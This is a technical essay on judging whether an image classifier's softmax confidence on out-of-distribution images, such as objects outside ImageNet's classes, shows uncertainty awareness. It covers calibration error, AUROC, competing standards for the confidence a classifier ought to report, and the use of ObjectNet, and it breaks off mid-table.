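# Judging a Classifier's Uncertainty from Its Confidence on Out-of-Distribution Images

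## The confidence histogram and the claim it is used to support

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, the standard benchmark collection of labelled photographs, have a list of 1,000 classes, and the usual kind cannot answer that none of them fits. Forks are not on the list. Given a photograph of a fork on a bare floor, such a classifier will output a wrong label, perhaps "spatula", along with a number between 0 and 1 that people commonly read as how sure the classifier is. That number might be 0.12 or 0.97, and a user who would discard the label at 0.12 would probably act on it at 0.97.

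A confidence histogram shows how often a classifier reports each confidence value across many pictures. Researchers make one from photographs of objects outside the classifier's list of classes. If most of the values are low, they often conclude that the classifier is "uncertainty-aware", meaning that its reported confidence reflects the limits of what it can classify.

### What the histogram plots

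For an input $x$, the last layer of the network produces one real number per class. These are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest $p_k$. That largest probability is the maximum softmax confidence, or "confidence" for short. The probabilities of the listed classes always sum to 1, so no probability is left for an object outside the list. With 1,000 classes, the minimum confidence is 0.001, which occurs when all the logits are equal.

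In practice, confidence is seldom near that floor. For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the top logit rises from 2 to 3, its probability rises to 0.84. The softmax is this sensitive because it exponentiates the logits. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, blame this sensitivity for the high confidence that classifiers often have on unfamiliar input. They fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

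Many papers instead plot the entropy of the whole output, $H(x) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and $\log K$ when every class has the same probability, so high entropy roughly corresponds to low confidence. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) uses the term "softmax confidence" for either measure.

### In and out of distribution

Images are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same source and the same classes as the training data. They are out-of-distribution (OOD) when the source or the classes differ. A teapot lying upside down in a bathtub is an example of covariate shift, a change in how images look with the classes held fixed, because ImageNet has a class for teapots. The fork is an example of semantic shift, a change in which classes appear. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*,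 distinguish the two because only the teapot has a correct answer among the classifier's labels. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) uses the term class-out-of-distribution for the second case.

A class counts as unseen here when it is missing from the classifier's output labels, even if an earlier stage of training included pictures of such objects. For ImageNet-1K, *In or Out?* (2023) also requires that an OOD image contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes. The fork had to lie on a bare floor because ImageNet has a class for dining tables, so the classifier could correctly label a table in the picture.

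### Calibration and the kinds of uncertainty

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with how often it is right: of the predictions it makes at 0.8, about 80% should be correct. The usual summary of any mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ predictions into $S$ bins by their confidence, and in each bin $B_s$ compares the share of correct predictions, $\text{acc}(B_s)$, with the mean confidence, $\text{conf}(B_s)$:

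$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. Sixty of them have a mean confidence of 0.9, and 48 of those are right, so the accuracy is 0.8 and the gap is 0.1. The other 40 have a mean confidence of 0.5, and 20 are right, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

A classifier can have a low ECE and still be useless. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a model which returns the overall class frequencies whatever the input is perfectly calibrated. ECE's accuracy term also requires a true label for each image, and fully OOD images have none. They give this as their reason for reporting histograms of confidence and entropy on such data.

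Uncertainty is called aleatoric or epistemic depending on its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data itself. For example, a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 is ambiguous to anyone, and more training examples would not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* gives the example of a digit classifier that receives a picture of clothing, and the fork is another example. The paper also describes the standard complaint that a softmax network can learn to spread its probability where classes overlap but fails to lower its confidence far from the training data. Either kind of uncertainty can lower the top probability, and we cannot tell from that number alone which one did.

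### From low values to awareness

Written out, the usual inference has four steps:

1. The object belongs to none of the classifier's classes, so every label available is wrong.
2. A classifier whose confidence reflects the limits of what it can classify would therefore put little probability on any one label.
3. On a set of such objects, the histogram of this classifier's confidence sits at low values.
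4. So this classifier's confidence reflects those limits, and the classifier is uncertainty-aware.

The first two steps appear almost word for word in *Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra* (2021), which tests a radar-signal classifier on kinds of object absent from its training data. The paper argues that the classifier cannot classify these objects correctly, so its output should ideally be uniform, or at least give low confidence to the most similar class. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2018) uses the term "uncertainty-aware" and says such a network's confidence should fall as the data move further from its training data. The paper tests this by measuring the share of OOD images that receive a confidence of 90% or more. A single network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, gave that much confidence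 to 54% of the handwritten digits it received.

Both results are negative, since the radar classifier also assigned very high confidence to the unfamiliar objects. The negative argument is reasonable, because if awareness implies low confidence, then high confidence counts against awareness. The positive reading needs the converse, that low confidence implies awareness, which steps 1 and 2 do not establish. A classifier can report low confidence on forks because it reports low confidence on everything. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports behaviour of this kind in models that match images to text. Its histograms compare the scores of correct predictions with the scores of errors on objects outside the list. The whole-image classifiers made many such errors at very high softmax scores. The object detectors, which locate objects within a picture, tended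 to give low scores to correct predictions, so a low score from one of them is weak evidence that the object is unfamiliar.

### Two claims in one histogram

Part of the difficulty is that "the classifier is unsure about unseen classes" can mean two things. It can mean that confidence on unseen classes is low, which is a claim about level. Or it can mean that confidence on unseen classes is lower than on known ones, which is a claim about separation, that is, about ordering. Write $c(x)$ for the confidence on image $x$. The claim about level is that $c(x)$ falls below some low value for most OOD images. The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random ID image gets higher confidence than a random OOD image, with ties counted as half:

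$$\text{AUROC} = P\bigl(c(x_{\text{ID}}) > c(x_{\text{OOD}})\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\bigl(c(x_{\text{ID}}) = c(x_{\text{OOD}})\bigr)$$

Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

Low confidence on OOD images does not imply that confidence separates them from ID images, or vice versa. A classifier that reports a confidence of 0.2 for every image has a histogram on unseen classes with a single bar at a low value, but its AUROC is 0.5. A classifier that reports 0.99 on every ID image and 0.90 on every image of an unseen class looks badly overconfident in the same histogram, but its AUROC is 1, and rejecting answers below 0.95 would remove every OOD image and keep every ID image. A histogram of OOD images alone can therefore show only whether confidence on them is low. Judging separation also requires a histogram of ID images from the same classifier.

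Papers often ask for both properties in one breath. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) plots entropy for ID and OOD images and wants high values on the second and many low values on the first. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022), a study of small networks that attach to a larger one to estimate its uncertainty, wants low confidence on OOD inputs and high confidence on ID ones. Its own results pull the two claims apart. On ImageNet-O, a set of images of concepts outside ImageNet-1K, the models were overconfident, so the claim about level fails. But as the ResNet and epinet models grew, their confidence rose on ImageNet and fell on ImageNet-O, so the gap between the averages widened. (ImageNet-O is a harsh test of level. Its makers judged difficulty by how badly one particular network, ResNet-50, did at detecting the images from its softmax output,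 as *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* notes.)

### Where the test comes from

The distinction was there from the start. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline detector: compute it for each image and treat low values as a sign of an error or an OOD input. For each pairing of training set and OOD set they gave the mean confidence on the OOD images beside the AUROC. A selection of the results, in per cent:

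| Training data | OOD images | Mean confidence on OOD images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN (photographs of scenes) | 72 | 95 |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN (photographs of scenes) | 56 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 77 | 97 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77 | 88 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | notMNIST (letters in various typefaces) | 92 | 85 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Uniform noise | 83 | 99 |

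In the two SUN rows, the CIFAR-100 classifier's mean confidence on the scenes is 16 points lower than the CIFAR-10 classifier's, but the CIFAR-10 classifier has the better separation. Judged by level, the CIFAR-100 classifier would therefore seem the more aware of the two. Its confidence is lower presumably partly because it has a harder task, with 100 classes and an error rate of about 21% on its own test set, and is less confident in general. In the noise rows, mean confidence is identical at 77%, yet the AUROC differs by nine points. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that the softmax probability is misleading when read as confidence in isolation, though it works well for telling the two groups of images apart. Their conclusion supports judging a classifier by separation and inferring nothing from the level.

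Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) introduced the histograms in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks, five by default, trained on the same data from different random starting points. If two networks each give 0.9 to a different label for the same image, neither label can exceed 0.5 in the average, so disagreement lowers confidence. The researchers trained networks on MNIST digits, tested them on digits and notMNIST letters, and plotted a histogram of entropy for each group. They had no true probabilities to compare with. They expected the outputs to be closer to uniform on the unseen classes than on the known ones, which is strictly an expectation about separation between the two groups.

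Entropy stayed low on the digits, as it should. On the letters it rose as the ensemble grew, and much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, a rival method that averages several passes through one network while randomly switching off some of its units. With dropout, a peak near zero entropy remained even for the letters. The ensemble also had a weakness, in that its members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

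Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment on ImageNet. They trained on the dog classes alone, tested on dogs and on everything else, and plotted histograms of both maximum probability and entropy. Uncertainty on the non-dogs improved as the ensemble grew. This is the closest of the early experiments to the fork example, but it is still easier than the problem an ordinary ImageNet classifier faces, because most other things look unlike dogs, whereas many household objects resemble at least one of 1,000 varied classes.

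Ovadia and colleagues then applied the same procedure to a range of uncertainty methods. After training on MNIST, most of them gave low entropy and high confidence on notMNIST; in the paper's words, they were "confidently wrong about completely OOD data." A second experiment weakens the positive reading of the histogram, because the method with the highest entropy on OOD images was not the best calibrated under shift. Among models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers, that method was temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant fitted on held-out data. On distorted CIFAR-10 images, however, its calibration error grew significantly as the distortion increased, and ensembles were better calibrated.

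The ensemble result now appears in textbooks such as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), which describes a single model whose entropy stays close to 0 on OOD images and an ensemble whose entropy rises with each added member.

### Current use, and the ObjectNet comparison

Tests on OOD data remain a routine check for new uncertainty methods. In *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, accepted at the machine learning conference ICML, Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026) compare their method with more than ten others. The main results have one column for accuracy, one for confidence estimation, and two for OOD detection. The choice of datasets follows earlier papers. For CIFAR-10, the OOD images are house numbers and CIFAR-100. On the house numbers, the new method scores 91.7 and Monte Carlo dropout 51.4. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, another measure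 of how well a ranking separates two groups. The ranking uses a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty instead of softmax confidence. The score depends only on the order of the images, not on how high their uncertainty estimates are. In astronomy, *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026) uses the entropy of the softmax output as its baseline for OOD detection. The stated reason is that OOD samples often yield more uncertain predictions than ID ones.

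Published plots of this general kind exist for full ImageNet classifiers. *Image Background Serves as Good Proxy for Out-of-distribution Data* (2023) plots the distribution of confidence on ImageNet against those on four other datasets: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Texture. With plain maximum softmax confidence, the ID and OOD curves overlap a good deal. The paper uses this overlap to judge how well confidence separates ID from OOD images, and reports that its own method, which learns from the backgrounds of training images, reduces the overlap.

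ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects, would bring the test closer to the fork because only some of its classes are also in ImageNet. Existing work tends to use the shared classes. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025), for instance, keeps only those, about 10,000 images, because its analysis requires knowing whether each prediction is right. No one seems to have published a confidence histogram for the classes that ImageNet lacks. To make one, a researcher would compute a trained ImageNet classifier's confidence on ImageNet's held-out images and on those ObjectNet classes, then plot the two distributions on the same axis. ObjectNet's photographs also look different from ImageNet's, so a gap between the distributions would mix semantic with covariate shift. A third histogram, for the shared classes, would give some idea of how much of the gap comes from the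 look of the pictures alone.

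## What confidence a classifier should report on an object outside its classes

Before plotting a classifier's confidence on forks, a researcher needs to decide what a good plot would look like. Published work supports at least four answers:

- The output should be uniform, with each of the $K$ classes at $1/K$.
- The classifier should have moderate confidence in the listed class that the object most resembles, such as "spatula" for the fork.
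- Confidence on such an object need not meet any requirement, because training does not determine it.
- The classifier should have an extra output for "none of these", and the softmax should only divide probability among the known classes.

Whether a histogram of confidences looks good or bad can depend on what confidence we think the classifier should report. Suppose a classifier with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which don't include forks, typically has a confidence of 0.35 on images of forks. Someone who expects the uniform value of 0.001 would find this far too high, since it is 350 times larger, but someone who expects moderate confidence in "spatula" would probably be satisfied with it.

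### Uniform output

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) say in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, at a minimum, a classifier should not be highly confident far from its training data. They reason that low confidence could prompt a self-driving car to consult other sensors, or a medical diagnosis system to consult a human doctor.

Strictly, this requirement covers inputs far from the training data, such as random noise, and it isn't obvious that a photograph of a fork is far from photographs of spatulas. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, extend the demand to objects from other classes. They split the probability of label $y$ for image $x$ according to whether the image is in-distribution or out-of-distribution:

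$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, \text{in})\,p(\text{in} \mid x) + p(y \mid x, \text{out})\,p(\text{out} \mid x)$$

The ordinary softmax gives $p(y \mid x, \text{in})$, and they set $p(y \mid x, \text{out})$ to $1/K$ for every class. They concede that a distribution over labels "might seem strange" for images that belong to none of them, but defend the uniform choice by arguing that OOD data typically have no relation to the task.

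Suppose the softmax gives "spatula" 0.9, and a separate estimate gives a probability of 0.2 that the image is in-distribution. With 1,000 classes, the confidence in "spatula" becomes 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 0.8, or about 0.18. As the separate estimate approaches 0, the confidence approaches 0.001. The order of the classes stays the same, so the classifier still predicts "spatula".

The uniform value depends on the number of classes. The radar study *Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra* has seven classes, so uniform output means a confidence of about 0.14. In *Reducing Overconfidence Predictions in Autonomous Driving Perception*, Melotti, Premebida and colleagues (2022) ask how confident a classifier of pedestrians, cars and cyclists is about an unexpected object on the road, and they prefer lower, smoother scores. With three classes, the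 confidence cannot go below about 0.33. A confidence of 0.35 would therefore be almost perfect for their classifier but very far from uniform for an ImageNet classifier.

Meinke and Hein also ask for higher confidence on images from the task, so a classifier that reports confidence $1/K$ on every image would not meet their requirements.

### Calibration error on a set of unseen classes

One might hope to avoid choosing a standard by asking only that the classifier be calibrated on the forks. Ovadia and colleagues objected that calibration error needs true labels, which fully OOD images lack. But we do know that every label on the classifier's list is wrong for a fork. On a set made up purely of unseen classes, accuracy is therefore zero in every bin, and the expected calibration error reduces to

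$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|0 - \text{conf}(B_s)\bigr| = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c(x_n)$$

The ECE on objects outside the classes equals the mean confidence. When Hein and colleagues showed pictures of clothing to a classifier of handwritten digits, its mean confidence was 0.654, so its ECE on those pictures was also 0.654. With $K$ classes, confidence is never below $1/K$, so the ECE can't be either, and even the best possible 1,000-class classifier has an ECE of 0.001 on forks.

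To be as "calibrated on OOD data" as possible in this sense, a classifier must therefore report the lowest confidence it can on every image. Calibration normally penalises underconfidence as well as overconfidence, but a classifier that is always wrong cannot be underconfident, so a confidence of 0.3 is better than 0.4, and 0.001 is better than both. Dividing all the logits by a very large constant would bring the ECE almost to its minimum without changing what the classifier has learned about forks.

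A low ECE on unseen classes also doesn't show whether the classifier is calibrated on a mix of images from known and unseen classes, which is what a deployed classifier usually receives. If 80 of 100 images show known classes and the other 20 show unseen ones, a classifier that labels 90% of the known ones correctly is right on 72 of the 100.

| Confidence on every image | ECE on the 20 unseen-class images | ECE on all 100 images |
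|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Just above 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.719 |

The classifier in the first row looks very poor on the unseen classes but is perfectly calibrated on the stream, and the classifier in the second row has nearly the opposite result. Calibration on a stream also depends on the share of images that show unseen classes. If half of them did, the first classifier would be right only 45% of the time, and a confidence of 0.72 would be too high.

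*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) avoids the problem by computing ECE on in-distribution data and using OOD images for a detection test. That seems the better practice, because ECE on a set containing only unseen classes is just the mean confidence, and calling it ECE implies that it measures something more.

### Moderate confidence in the most similar class

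A person who had to label the fork from ImageNet's list would probably choose "spatula" over "beagle", because forks and spatulas are both utensils with long handles. A uniform output discards that information. Under the radar study's standard, a classifier can favor the most similar class, but only with *low* confidence, which is stricter than allowing moderate confidence.

Meinke and Hein's formula shows when moderate confidence is reasonable. If only the fork's handle is visible, the object might well be a spatula, and we could set $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ at 0.5. With the same softmax value of 0.9, the confidence in "spatula" is then about 0.45. But if the tines are visible, the object is clearly not a spatula, and the formula again gives nearly uniform output. The argument for moderate confidence therefore applies only to ambiguous pictures of forks.

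In practice, confidence does tend to follow resemblance. Hein and colleagues reported these mean confidences for their classifier of handwritten digits, first with normal training and then after training it towards uniform output on noise:

| Images | Normal training | Trained towards uniform output on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Photographs in shades of grey | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Clothing | 0.65 | 0.24 |
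| Letters | 0.82 | 0.75 |

With ten digit classes, the lowest possible confidence is 0.10. Confidence on the letters hardly changed, and Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce on images whose structure is more similar to the digits. Some of the confidence on letters is presumably legitimate, since a letter O can be indistinguishable from a zero. Still, 0.82 is high for a set of letters as a whole.

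A classifier may even be more likely to report high confidence when none of its classes fits the image. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, which reported the overconfidence on ImageNet-O, found reasonable confidence on ImageNet-A, whose images do belong to training classes. The paper hypothesizes that models may pick up some features of the correct class in ImageNet-A images alongside distracting ones, and that competition between these features would keep confidence moderate. An ImageNet-O image has no correct class to provide competing features, so a few features might dominate. If this is right, a classifier trained in the usual way has no general tendency towards moderate confidence on unseen classes.

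The standard is also hard to check from a histogram of confidences. For an image of a fork, a confidence of 0.4 in "spatula" falls in the same bar as 0.4 in "beagle", although only "spatula" is a sensible answer. The evaluator would also have to look at the predicted labels and decide in advance which labels count as similar and what range of confidence counts as moderate.

### No requirement

The softmax estimates $p(y \mid x, \text{in})$, the probability of each class given that the object belongs to one of them. *Free Lunch for Generating Effective Outlier Supervision* (2023) makes this condition explicit by factoring the probability of a known class into the probability that the image is in-distribution and the probability of the class given that it is.

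Training fits the conditional part only on images of known classes. Two networks could agree on every ImageNet photograph while one reports a confidence of 0.1 on a fork and the other reports 0.9. Their training losses would be identical, so we cannot use the training data to determine which confidence is right.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) base a general criticism on this point in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier trained only to tell trucks from cars may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog happens to share some of the features that distinguish trucks from cars. Its training doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes dogs from vehicles. The paper separates label uncertainty, which concerns the correct label among the known classes, from OOD uncertainty, which concerns whether the image comes from the training distribution. Softmax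 confidence addresses only label uncertainty. On this view, a histogram of confidence on forks measures something the classifier wasn't trained to get right.

Some researchers exclude images of objects outside the classifier's classes. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018) studies confidence on images that differ from the training data but still have a correct label. It leaves out "non-applicable" images, such as a pizza shown to a cat classifier.

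A deployed classifier will receive images of objects outside its classes, such as the pizza, and will report a confidence for them. Hein and colleagues' self-driving car needs some protection against unfamiliar objects. Anyone who sets no requirement for the softmax confidence on such images must therefore say what other part of the system will prevent it from reporting the fork to the user as a spatula with confidence 0.97.

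Confidence can still carry information about unseen classes, but whether it does has to be tested. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models with softmax confidence and similar scores, setting each threshold to accept 95% of ID images. On average, these thresholds also accepted over 60% of the OOD images. A score unrelated to whether an image was ID or OOD would have accepted 95% of them, so the scores do help, but they are poor filters because they still let through most OOD images.

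### Two meanings of a flat output

Low confidence on an object outside the classifier's classes, such as a fork, is supposed to mean that no class fits, but a flat softmax output can also mean that several classes fit well. Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024), in *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning*, give the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs that outputs [0.5, 0.5] for a picture containing one of each. The classifier may have found strong evidence for both animals, and it might have given [0.9, 0.9] if it could score each label separately. The softmax cannot produce those scores because its outputs must sum to 1.

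The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, scores each label separately. If the logits for cat and dog are both 2.2, it gives each label 0.9, a strong match, and if both are −2.2, it gives each 0.1, which indicates no match. The softmax gives [0.5, 0.5] in both cases because it depends only on the differences between logits.

A classifier can also output uneven probabilities for an image that matches none of its classes. In another example, Fakour and colleagues suppose that the same classifier outputs [0.15, 0.85] for a cactus. Judged by confidence alone, the cactus would seem more like the training images than the picture of a cat and dog together.

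Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, describe the ambiguity with a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. It has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ per class, and the average probability it gives to class $k$ is $\alpha_k / \sum_j \alpha_j$. For two classes, the parameters (100, 100) and (1, 1) both average [0.5, 0.5]. With (100, 100), the distribution is concentrated near an even split, which suits a familiar but ambiguous input. With (1, 1), every split is equally likely, which suits an unfamiliar input. If $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, where $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, the average is exactly the softmax output, and the overall size of the parameters cancels out. Standard training doesn't determine that size, so we cannot simply recover it from an ordinary classifier's logits.

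Malinin and Gales instead train a network to produce concentrated distributions on known classes and flat ones on OOD examples. The two can still be hard to tell apart. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) cites an analysis of ambiguous inputs from known classes, in which the distribution was often flatter for wrong predictions than for correct ones.

The ambiguity matters on real photographs because many ImageNet pictures contain objects from more than one class. Li and colleagues found that models are much less certain about these pictures than about other ID images, and distinguish them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found that, in models trained on partly mislabelled data, low-confidence mistakes on known classes also overlapped with OOD images in energy score, which, like confidence, is computed from the logits.

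Even when a classifier has many classes, an output of 0.01 can come from an image that matches many of them well. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, and a classifier could spread its probability over all of them when shown a blurred photograph of a dog.

### A separate output for "none of these"

An extra output removes this particular ambiguity, at least in principle. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) defines the task as learning a predictor that returns either one of the known classes or "ood". Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Open-World Uncertainty Modeling for Confidence Calibration*, build a probabilistic version. Their network produces $K+1$ logits, and the softmax runs over all of them:

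$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K+1} e^{z_j}}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K+1$$

The last probability, $p_{K+1}$, stands for "none of these". Dividing any other $p_k$ by $1 - p_{K+1}$ gives the probability of class $k$ given that the object belongs to a known class. The classifier can now output [0.5, 0.5, 0] for the picture of a cat and a dog, and [0, 0, 1] for the cactus.

Adding an extra output for OOD images is closer to the uniform standard than it looks. The fork has a softmax value of 0.9 for "spatula" and a probability of 0.8 of being OOD. Meinke and Hein divide the 0.8 equally among the 1,000 classes, which adds 0.0008 to each, while a classifier with the extra output assigns the whole 0.8 to that output. The confidence in "spatula" is about 0.18 either way, so a histogram of the highest known-class probability would look almost the same.

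With a "none of these" output, the fork now has a correct answer, so accuracy on unseen classes can rise above zero, and the evaluator can test calibration over all $K+1$ outcomes together. A good classifier of this kind would give forks a high probability of "none of these", so a histogram of the largest of all $K+1$ outputs should be concentrated at *high* values. The evaluator should instead plot $p_{K+1}$ itself or the largest probability among the known classes.

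The main difficulty is training the extra label, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, no data exist for it. They use artificial feature vectors sampled from the model itself. Others collect real examples to form a background class. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) compared this approach with training the network to have high entropy on unknown inputs. In a ResNet-18 network, the background class did better at very low false positive rates, but a variant of the entropy training that also reduced the size of the network's features for unknown inputs did better still. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the accompanying illustration used letters as the background and characters from Devanagari, an Indian script, as the unknown inputs.

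Li and colleagues tested how far a background class generalises. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but could not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A "none of these" output trained on furniture might similarly fail to reject forks.

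### Stating a criterion before plotting

| Standard | What to plot for the unseen classes | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform output | Confidence | Nearly every value is within a stated tolerance of $1/K$ |
| Moderate confidence in the most similar class | Confidence, together with the predicted labels | Values fall in a range fixed in advance, on labels judged similar in advance |
| No requirement | Nothing, unless confidence will serve as a filter | No level passes or fails; a filter passes if its separation from ID images meets a stated target |
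| "None of these" output | The probability of "none of these" | Values are high on unseen classes and low on known ones |

Any test for uniform output needs a tolerance, because a trained network will almost never assign exactly $1/K$ to each of $K$ classes. Meinke and Hein run their worst-case tests in regions where their method guarantees a confidence below 1.1 times the uniform value. For 1,000 classes that limit would be 0.0011, and I would not expect an ordinary ImageNet classifier's confidence to be nearly that low on photographs of household objects.

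Someone who calls a histogram "low" when most of its values are under 0.2 is therefore using a much looser criterion, which needs its own justification. The decision that depends on the confidence can reasonably provide one. If a user will act on any label with confidence above 0.5, the evaluator can state beforehand what share of unseen-class images may exceed 0.5 and what share of correctly labelled known-class images must exceed it.

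## Choosing the out-of-distribution images

A researcher might require that a classifier give confidence above 0.5 to no more than 5% of images from unseen classes. Whether the classifier passes depends heavily on which images are used. Dark, oddly angled photographs would make the criterion easy to meet, while pictures chosen because a similar classifier was overconfident on them would make it nearly impossible to meet. If some of the pictures show objects that do have an ImageNet class, high confidence on them may not be a fault.

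ObjectNet is a reasonable place to start because it contains forks and many other household objects outside ImageNet's classes. But it was designed to measure accuracy under difficult conditions, which can lower confidence by themselves.

### What ObjectNet contains

Photographs on the web tend to show a chair upright, from a familiar angle, in a place where people expect chairs. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* to remove such regularities. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to photograph objects in their own homes. The instructions for each picture specified a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), a viewpoint (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations, all sampled at random. The worker's phone showed an animated box moving into the required position, and the worker turned the object to match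 it.

Workers normally got only a short verbal description of the object, since a sample picture might have steered them towards one kind of chair, for example. Forks and spoons were exceptions. People disagreed so much about how to label the sides of a fork that Barbu and colleagues supplied rough sketches.

In all, 5,982 workers took 95,824 pictures, and 50,000 of these passed manual checks, the same number as in ImageNet's test set. About 23% of the pictures were photographs of screens, taken by workers who didn't own the object. Barbu and colleagues removed these because they are very easy for classifiers. They also removed pictures from places that employ many workers, where the same backgrounds would keep recurring.

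The final collection has 313 classes, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet and 200 do not. A copy of the project's website in Longterm Wiki's *ObjectNet* gives the same counts. An average class has about 160 images, so the unseen classes should supply roughly 32,000 images and the known ones 18,000. A researcher should still count the images, because the known-class set in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* was much smaller than 18,000, perhaps because it matched class names more strictly.

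### Borders and the licence

Every ObjectNet image has a thin red border, which lets anyone who finds the image online recognize it as part of a test set and keep it out of their training data. The border must come off before the image goes into a classifier. Barbu and colleagues give its width as one pixel, but according to Hugging Face's *ObjectNet*, a copy on a site for sharing datasets and models, the border in the original files is two pixels wide. If so, cropping one pixel from each side would leave a red line around every ObjectNet image, which ImageNet images don't have.

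The amount to crop also depends on the copy. In Hugging Face's *ObjectNet (720P Shortest Edge)*, the two-pixel border was removed, the larger images were shrunk, and a one-pixel border was then added. In either case, cropping should come before any further resizing, which would blend the red into neighbouring pixels. Both copies list the ImageNet classes that overlap with each ObjectNet class, so the ObjectNet classes with an empty list are the candidates for the unseen set.

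The terms in Hugging Face's *objectnet / LICENSE* allow free research and commercial use, but nobody may use ObjectNet to tune the parameters of any model, and images posted online must keep their border. Plotting a histogram changes no parameters, so the licence permits it. Fitting a temperature on ObjectNet or training a "none of these" output on its images of forks would break the rule against tuning. The terms don't mention rejection thresholds, but choosing one on other data avoids any doubt about whether the rule covers them. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* tests a confidence filter on the known classes. It tunes the filter's two settings on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set with ImageNet's classes, and keeps ObjectNet for the final test.

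### New objects in unfamiliar photographs

An ObjectNet photograph of a fork can combine semantic shift, because the class is new to the classifier, with covariate shift, because the fork may be standing on end in a bathroom. Either shift could lower the classifier's confidence.

How objects are photographed greatly affects accuracy. Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers on the 113 known classes and found that performance was 40–45% lower than on the same classes in ImageNet. Accuracy differed by about 15% between the best and worst backgrounds, 20% between the best and worst rotations, and 15% between viewpoints. When only images with favourable conditions were kept, accuracy mostly returned to its usual level. In preliminary results, people were around 95% accurate.

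ResNet-152, a large version of a standard image network, was right on only 29% of the known-class ObjectNet images it was tested on. If it were perfectly calibrated on them, its mean confidence would be 0.29. So a mean of about 0.3 on ObjectNet's *unseen* classes would be no evidence that the classifier responds to new classes, because a calibrated classifier would be just as unsure about ObjectNet's images of known classes, such as teapots.

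Barbu and colleagues made a one-time exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on its images of known classes. Accuracy rose from 29% to 45% with 16 images per class, but only to 50% with 64. A classifier may therefore have good reason to be unsure about many of these pictures, even after training on similar ones.

### A comparison of four sets

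We can separate the two changes by varying them one at a time, which takes four sets of images:

| | Looks like ImageNet | Looks like ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| **Known classes** | ImageNet validation images, mean confidence $a$ | ObjectNet's known classes, mean confidence $b$ |
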